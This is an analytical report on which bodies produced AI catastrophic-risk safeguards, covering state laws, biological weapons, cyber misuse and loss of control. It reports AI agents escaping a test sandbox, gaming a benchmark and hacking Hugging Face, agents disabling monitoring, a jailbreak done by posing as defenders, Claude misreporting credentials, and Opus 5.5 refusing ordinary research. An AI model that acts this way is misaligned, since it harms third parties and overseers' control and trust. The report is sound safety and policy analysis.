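Most of the risk management in these laws was already common among leading developers. Before SB 53 took effect, nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, eleven covered the security of model weights and all twelve had some provision for accountability and updates. SB 53 lets a company meet its duty to report on a new model by including the information in its model card. The law requires less on halting a release than many companies had promised. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards before releasing a model, while nine frameworks contain conditions for not releasing it.

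The new parts mainly concern accountability. A large developer that breaks its framework can now face a penalty, whereas before it could ignore or rewrite the document without legal consequences. It may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and it may not make misleading claims about its compliance. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

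Making companies liable for their own promises may encourage them to promise less. A company that commits to stop training at a particular test score creates a clear way to break the law, which it could avoid by writing only that it may consider stopping. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Without minimum standards, the companies with the most specific frameworks could face the most legal risk.

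New York and Illinois go further. New York's new office can write rules and may require additional reports, so developers' duties could grow without new legislation. Illinois will require an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company. The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. The law firm Akerman argues that those two states do not yet have a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

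Developers produced most of the methods for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and legislatures produced most of the duties to report on them. SB 53 extends the methods to companies that hadn't adopted them voluntarily, but the effect is probably modest because many of the companies rich enough to qualify already had frameworks. Both developers' decisions and frontier statutes support the catastrophic-risk statement, so dividing the credit between them doesn't affect whether it is true. It does affect the number of safeguards counted, since a threshold that OpenAI wrote in 2023 and had to publish under SB 53 in 2026 is one safeguard and shouldn't be counted twice.

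### Enforcement and practice

No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported as of mid-November 2026. The nearest thing to one is California's investigation of OpenAI over the cyberattack of July 2026, in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI that autumn and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

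The lawsuit that followed in November alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from those practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53, though the suit may include one.

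The state has plausible reasons to rely on older law. SB 53 gives the attorney general a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, but its penalty section doesn't provide for court-ordered changes to a company's practices. The Hugging Face attack may also not have been a "critical safety incident" under the act. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the press accounts mention none of these. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Another event in the state's case might fit better. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

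The attack also shows that a published policy is weak evidence of how a company behaves. OpenAI's framework was more than two and a half years old, and SB 53 had been in force for six months, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has since cut its training systems off from the internet and now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. These safeguards could be important, but California doesn't require an audit that would let an outsider confirm they are in place.

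Incident reports will help outsiders only a little. SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether officials have persuaded a developer to change something without going to court.

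## Case history: biological weapons, 2022 to 2026

A case history can establish which safeguard came first and who decided to put it in force, while a count of documents reveals little about either. For example, if a company restricted its chatbot a year before any law required it to, the law did not produce the restriction.

Biological weapons should be an easy case for the catastrophic-risk statement. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all cover them, and there is no known victim of an AI-assisted biological attack who could have sued.

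### Where someone could stop an attack

Getting information from a chatbot is a small part of a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra explains that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Others besides AI companies could intervene at several of these steps. The table lists the main safeguards and who decided to put them in force.

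| Point in the process | Safeguard | Producer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model's release | Tests of how much it could help an attacker | AI developers | In force |
| During a conversation | Training to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges) | AI developers | In force |
| Access to an account | Checks on who may use a less restricted model | AI developers | In force at some companies |
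| Ordering DNA | Checks on the order and the customer | DNA suppliers; the White House for federally funded buyers | Voluntary checks in force; federal rule taking effect in stages |
| Work with pathogens | Limits on possession and research | Legislatures and government agencies | In force, mostly from before modern AI |

At the start of 2022, no AI developer had published a framework with a threshold for biological risk. DNA suppliers already screened orders, and governments restricted work with dangerous pathogens.

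Those older measures count as AI safeguards only if someone meant them to reduce harm from AI, and most pathogen controls were not meant to do that. A possible exception is the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, which also calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). DNA screening has qualified since April 2024, when the White House science office, OSTP, issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under an executive order on AI. The framework describes itself as a way to manage the risks of AI.

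### The first stronger safeguards on models

By May 2025, six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had adopted similar biological thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six belong, compares the thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Their common criterion is whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

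In its threshold, Anthropic assumes attackers with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to work, and compares the model with what was online in 2023. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available at the time. None of the six puts a number on "significant" help. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, developers have to use their own judgment, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same test results.

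Anthropic first applied the level 3 safeguards in its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had all been at level 2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 requires stronger barriers to misuse and security against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a government. The company had started preparing these measures when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

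Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed level 3. But its policy also requires the higher level when the company hasn't established that a model is far enough below the threshold, and Opus 4's improved test results made that harder to establish. Anthropic called its decision to apply level 3 precautionary. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under level 2 at the same time.

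In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold.

No frontier statute was in force when the two companies acted, so Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly the producers of these safeguards.

In 2026, Anthropic was still tightening its biological safeguards as its models improved. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 shows users a notice that it is more capable than earlier Opus models and therefore has stronger safeguards, which may flag biology research. The researcher and a colleague asked several models about a technique for removing human cells from a patient's sample so that a laboratory can study the microbes in it. Opus 5.5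 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models from other companies answered. The refusal shows that a safeguard against catastrophe can also block ordinary medical research, though one question can't show how often this happens.

### A laboratory test of the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before anyone had published a large experiment on whether chatbots help beginners do this kind of laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported one the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.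 The virus they tried to produce was harmless and is common in research.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but that difference could also be due to chance.

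The trial is weak evidence that chatbots gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbot users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So these models probably gave a modest benefit, and are unlikely to have given a very large one on the average task.

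The trial made the task easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. It supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and it simplified some of the work. But it used models from mid-2025, and newer models are more capable. The chatbots also ran without their safety classifiers, so the result is evidence about how dangerous an unguarded model was, but not about whether the developers' safeguards work. Testing the safeguards would require a comparison with people using the same models with the classifiers on.

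A reanalysis gives more reason for concern about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chatbot users' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, choosing and joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right pieces. Many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which makes the success rate for the hands-on step as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having started with the right materials.

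Bad advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures that people had blamed on inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Better advice might still not lead to many more successes in the laboratory, and only another trial could show whether it would.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA order it from a specialised supplier. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common protocol for comparing each order with known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, writing from inside one of these companies in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, supports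 the arrangement but calls it "largely an honor system", because a supplier that skips the checks can win orders that others refuse.

Both the government and the industry contributed to the protocol. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) reports that the government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, which companies then turned into industry standards. Much of the idea came from officials, but suppliers put it into practice by choosing to screen.

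To make screening harder to avoid, the 2024 framework required life scientists with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. In May 2025, a new president ordered agencies by executive order to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that campaigns for compulsory screening.

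The new policy is stricter than the old one. Suppliers to federally funded scientists must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

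The policy still doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or individuals. Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, relays further criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the shortest sequences escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford considers compulsory checks real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

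The policy takes effect in stages until October 2027, so DNA screening in late 2026 was still largely the suppliers' own. Screening was also more fragile than it would have been under a law, because one president's order had created the federal requirement and the next president's order had withdrawn it.

Congress could make screening compulsory for everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The House also has a bill, H.R. 10197, and a California bill, AB 1864, would set similar rules for that state. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

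AI developers have joined the pressure for a law. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The foundation, a think tank, helped organise the letter. If Congress passes such a law, Congress will be the producer of the new safeguard, and DNA suppliers will do most of the work of implementing it.

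Screening also needs regular updates as AI improves. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some proteins redesigned with AI could get past screening software in computer tests, though they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The companies that make the software released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These safeguards against an AI risk came from the screening software companies, not from an AI developer's framework or a statute.

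Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that new ways of assembling DNA mean that gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current protocols unless suppliers improve them. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

### Open-weight models and specialised biology models

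A developer's classifiers and account checks work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The developer's last dependable chance to prevent misuse is therefore before release, when it can test the model and keep the weights private.

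Some developers haven't publicly committed to any fixed standard for making that decision. The open-weight models in the blog test included Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one from DeepSeek. Neither company was among the twelve with published frameworks at the end of 2025.

Specialised biology models learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text, and some can design new biological sequences. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Fairly small models can do this work, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times, so many will probably fall below the computing threshold in the three state laws.

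That leaves most decisions to the scientists who build these models. The Evo 2 team, for example, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This was a developer's safeguard too, but the developer was a research group without a frontier safety framework. Someone who downloads an open model can train it further on data the team excluded.

### Developers' share of the protection

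AI developers produced the safeguards in three of the table's five rows, but that majority depends on the table listing testing, refusals and account checks separately. If those were combined into one row for model-level protection, developers would account for one row of three, or one of two without the older pathogen controls.

Developers produced most of the biological safeguards built into AI models, and they did so before any statute required it. DNA suppliers, screening software companies and the federal government, which used its research funding as leverage, shared the work of safeguarding the whole path to a weapon. Courts and attorneys general produced none of the safeguards traced here. The case supports the catastrophic-risk statement for chatbots that companies run themselves, but leaves it in doubt for biological risk as a whole. That doubt grows as open-weight models improve,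 because a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used.

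## Case history: cyber misuse

AI-assisted cyberattacks have many known victims, while AI-assisted biological attacks have none. Governments have had laws against hacking and agencies to fight it for decades. The catastrophic-risk statement holds here only if developers have produced more AI safeguards than institutions that had a long head start.

### How a developer stops an attacker

A developer can see what customers ask its models to do, so it may notice an attack before the victim does. Large developers employ threat-intelligence teams that detect suspicious activity, work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, warn victims and the authorities, and publish what they learned.

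Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an attack that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They had also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This got them past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, until the activity had gone on long enough to trigger detection.

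Investigators spent ten days tracing the operation. They attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they labelled GTG-1002, and banned its accounts as they found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, and published its report in November.

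The bans came too late to prevent the break-ins, and they only cut off the group's access to Anthropic's models. The improved classifiers could matter more because they apply to every later user.

Attribution is more convincing when outsiders already know the attackers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one attacker had registered with an email address that reportedly was also used to send phishing messages.

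### Doubts about the GTG-1002 report

Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It based this figure on the pace and volume of requests but didn't publish a calculation, and Claude's share depends on what one measures. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the break-in. Claude's share was at least 86% when measured by time. People's share would be much larger if measured by important decisions, since they chose the targets, approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

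Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that several security researchers doubted the claim. Some said that AI agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. That view of agents in general now looks wrong, since agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the break-in can't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

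The lack of technical evidence was a more serious problem. Security investigators often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an attacker's network addresses or malicious files, so that other organisations can look for them on their own systems. Anthropic's report had none, so defenders couldn't use it to check whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. One security consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

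### The 2026 reports

Anthropic's next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does list indicators of compromise for several groups. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows its main hacking cases.

| Anthropic's label | Attackers | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one agency |
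| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organisations targeted |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Data stolen from about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking and after money | About 30 AI companies attacked in about four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations tracked, with internal access to at least 14 |

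The attackers in the last three rows used stolen API keys, secret codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one for about three weeks. Bans work poorly against this method because the account belongs to an innocent customer, whose ordinary requests hide the attacker's.

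Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft's investigators described the method GTG-20006 used to attack guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Their account makes the attack more credible, but only Anthropic could see how much Claude contributed to it.

OpenAI's recent reports contain less about hacking. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scams and propaganda, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes one of its hacking cases, in which accounts probably linked to Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to develop malware and tools for stealing credentials. But OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two propaganda campaigns and no break-ins. In October 2026, OpenAI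 reported on Russian and Iranian propaganda and didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. This change may reflect what OpenAI chose to publish, so it isn't evidence that hackers stopped using ChatGPT.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about how much AI had changed hacking. OpenAI wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster, while Anthropic called GTG-1002 a fundamental shift. Anthropic's 2026 report brings the two views closer. It found familiar techniques such as phishing and stolen passwords in every case, but it found single attackers running operations that used to need a team.

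### Limits on the most capable models

A developer can also prevent most people from using a model's strongest hacking abilities. But defenders need the same abilities, for example to find weaknesses in their own software, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) explains. One answer is to set different limits for different users.

OpenAI's limits became stricter as its models improved. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, though only as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model could automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for useful weaknesses. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical-level model on September 1. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but the public version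 refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers gets the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Such limits can stop an attack before it harms anyone, which a ban often can't, but they depend on how well approved users protect their accounts. Anthropic reports that criminals try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

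Anthropic also found no hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is weaker evidence that the limits work, because Anthropic tightly controlled access to Mythos, Fable was offline for part of the period, and the company could only report misuse it had noticed.

### An order from the Commerce Department

Fable was offline because of the strongest government intervention in this area. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

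Officials were worried about a way to get around Fable's limits on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given it detailed written support for its position. Some of the pressure may have come from Amazon. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) says Amazon reportedly raised concerns about Mythos with the Treasury Secretary, who didn't directly oversee AI testing.

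The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with stricter limits. As part of its agreement with the government, Anthropic added filters that redirect some cybersecurity requests from Fable to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

This is a counterexample to the catastrophic-risk statement. The department counts as an established regulator here because its export-control powers are older than the models, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of its kind of those powers. Anthropic built the new filters, but if the agreement requires the company to keep them, the department is their producer, under the same convention that credits a settlement's binding terms to the public body involved. If Anthropic is free to remove them, they are Anthropic's safeguard, and the government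 applied pressure.

The episode also shows the weakness of improvised regulation. An order aimed at foreign nationals also cut off American defenders from the models, and the public never saw a standard that Anthropic had failed to meet.

### Advice, tests and criminal law

Most other public measures informed people without changing a model or cutting off an attacker. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, for example, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Slaughter and May report that the period was 90 days until industry objected, and that companies don't need the government's approval to release a model. Six companies later signed a White House accord, also voluntary, to monitor their models for cyber risks (Crowell & Moring,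 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

Security agencies mainly help defenders. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners publish advisories with the kind of indicators that Anthropic's 2025 report lacked. In November 2023, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and other agencies issued *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which advise developers on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The guidelines are voluntary, and neither they nor the advisories cut off an attacker's access to a model.

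The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives developers more specific information because it tests their models. In September 2026 it reported on an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches a target through its software suppliers) on systems outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). As with the biology trial, these results are evidence of what the model could do without its safeguards, so they don't show whether the safeguards work. AISI can't order OpenAI to change or withhold a model.

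Criminal law allows courts to imprison hackers, a penalty no developer can impose. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dates from 1986 and the UK's Computer Misuse Act from 1990, so prosecutors don't need a new law to charge someone who hacks with Claude. The June order directs the US Attorney General to prioritize such crimes. A prison sentence stops a hacker from using any company's model, but it usually comes after the damage, and American courts can rarely reach people who work for the Russian or Chinese government.

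### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Almost all the public evidence about bans and classifiers comes from the companies that operate them. Attackers who escape notice never appear in their reports, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. Nobody can calculate the safeguards' success rate, because the total number of attackers who used these models is unknown. The published numbers also aren't comparable, since OpenAI counts the networks it disrupted (40 in total), while Anthropic mostly counts the organisations each attacker targeted.

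An accurate count of bans still wouldn't reveal how many attacks they stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that this leaves investigators with "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). A banned attacker can also move to an open-weight model. OpenAI has reported that China's online operations against its critics already emphasise Chinese open-weight models that run on the operators' own computers.

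### Which harms these safeguards address

Developers produced most of the cyber safeguards that act directly on AI models, with the Commerce Department's intervention as the main exception. Hacking laws, like most controls on pathogens, don't meet the definition of an AI safeguard because they predate modern AI. If these laws and general security advice counted, public bodies would have a much larger share. The June order made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors without creating a new offence.

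The kind of harm is a bigger problem for the claimed split. Most of Anthropic's hacking cases involved spying, data theft or extortion, and none of its accounts describes mass casualties. The French-speaking activist, for example, used tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data to build a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Those people's loss of privacy is a present harm. The monitoring that caught the activist could also catch someone preparing to shut down a power grid. The same safeguards therefore support the catastrophic-risk statement but count against the present-harm statement, because they protect people from privacy loss and fraud even though no court or established regulator produced them.

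## Case history: loss of control

Anthropic banned the accounts of hackers who had used its model against its rules. Loss of control involves no such attacker, and it often happens during training or testing, where customers and regulators can't see it. Developers are therefore the most likely to produce safeguards, and the main question is whether anyone else produced any.

California's legislature is the clearest example of a producer of safeguards against loss of control, because SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally. The companies produced the measures that act directly on models, and OpenAI changed many of its own after July 2026.

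### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, copies that carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no one had told them to attack another company.

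The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that they were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating, but they continued because they expected the scoring to check their method too. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

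OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. An outside evaluator relying on those leaders for information would probably have missed the problem too.

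The incident fits the definition of loss of control because OpenAI neither intended the attack nor stopped it while it was happening. But it was far from a catastrophe. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

### Monitoring, isolation and training

Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the internal use of its frontier models and on their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader system in which detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. If they find something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions and its available reasoning for signs of unauthorised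 access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run should therefore stop within about an hour of detection. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

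OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so a company in a hurry has a reason to reduce it. Agents can also disable the monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October.

Isolation limits the damage when monitoring fails. OpenAI now requires stronger barriers around any work that runs code written by a model. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one system shouldn't by itself give an agent access to the internet. This protection can work even if no one understands why a model misbehaves, but engineers have to find the weaknesses before the model does.

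The company also changed how it trains models, to discourage cheating and to encourage more honesty about their actions. It says it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. It hasn't said which test results would be good enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had applied that requirement.

Thresholds for automated AI research address a different danger, which is that a model able to do much of the work of building its successor might improve faster than people can check it. The leading frameworks cover this ability. But an agent can escape a badly isolated test without being able to automate AI research, so such a threshold is a poor guide to when a developer needs better isolation.

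Most of these measures apply inside AI companies, before release. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers and researchers pay too little attention to what happens afterwards. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Stronger barriers around test systems do nothing about another risk the paper warns of, that people may check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and gradually let it make decisions they never meant to delegate.

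### The training pauses

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold.

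Anthropic first said its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim was already doubtful because Anthropic had found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

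OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. It stopped all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

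Despite this, OpenAI announced on December 2 that it would make its Astra models available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

A pause is a safeguard while it lasts, since a model that isn't running can't escape. Its longer-term value depends on what the company fixes during the pause and on the conditions it sets for restarting. OpenAI set those conditions itself and decided when it had met them.

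### What outside evaluators changed

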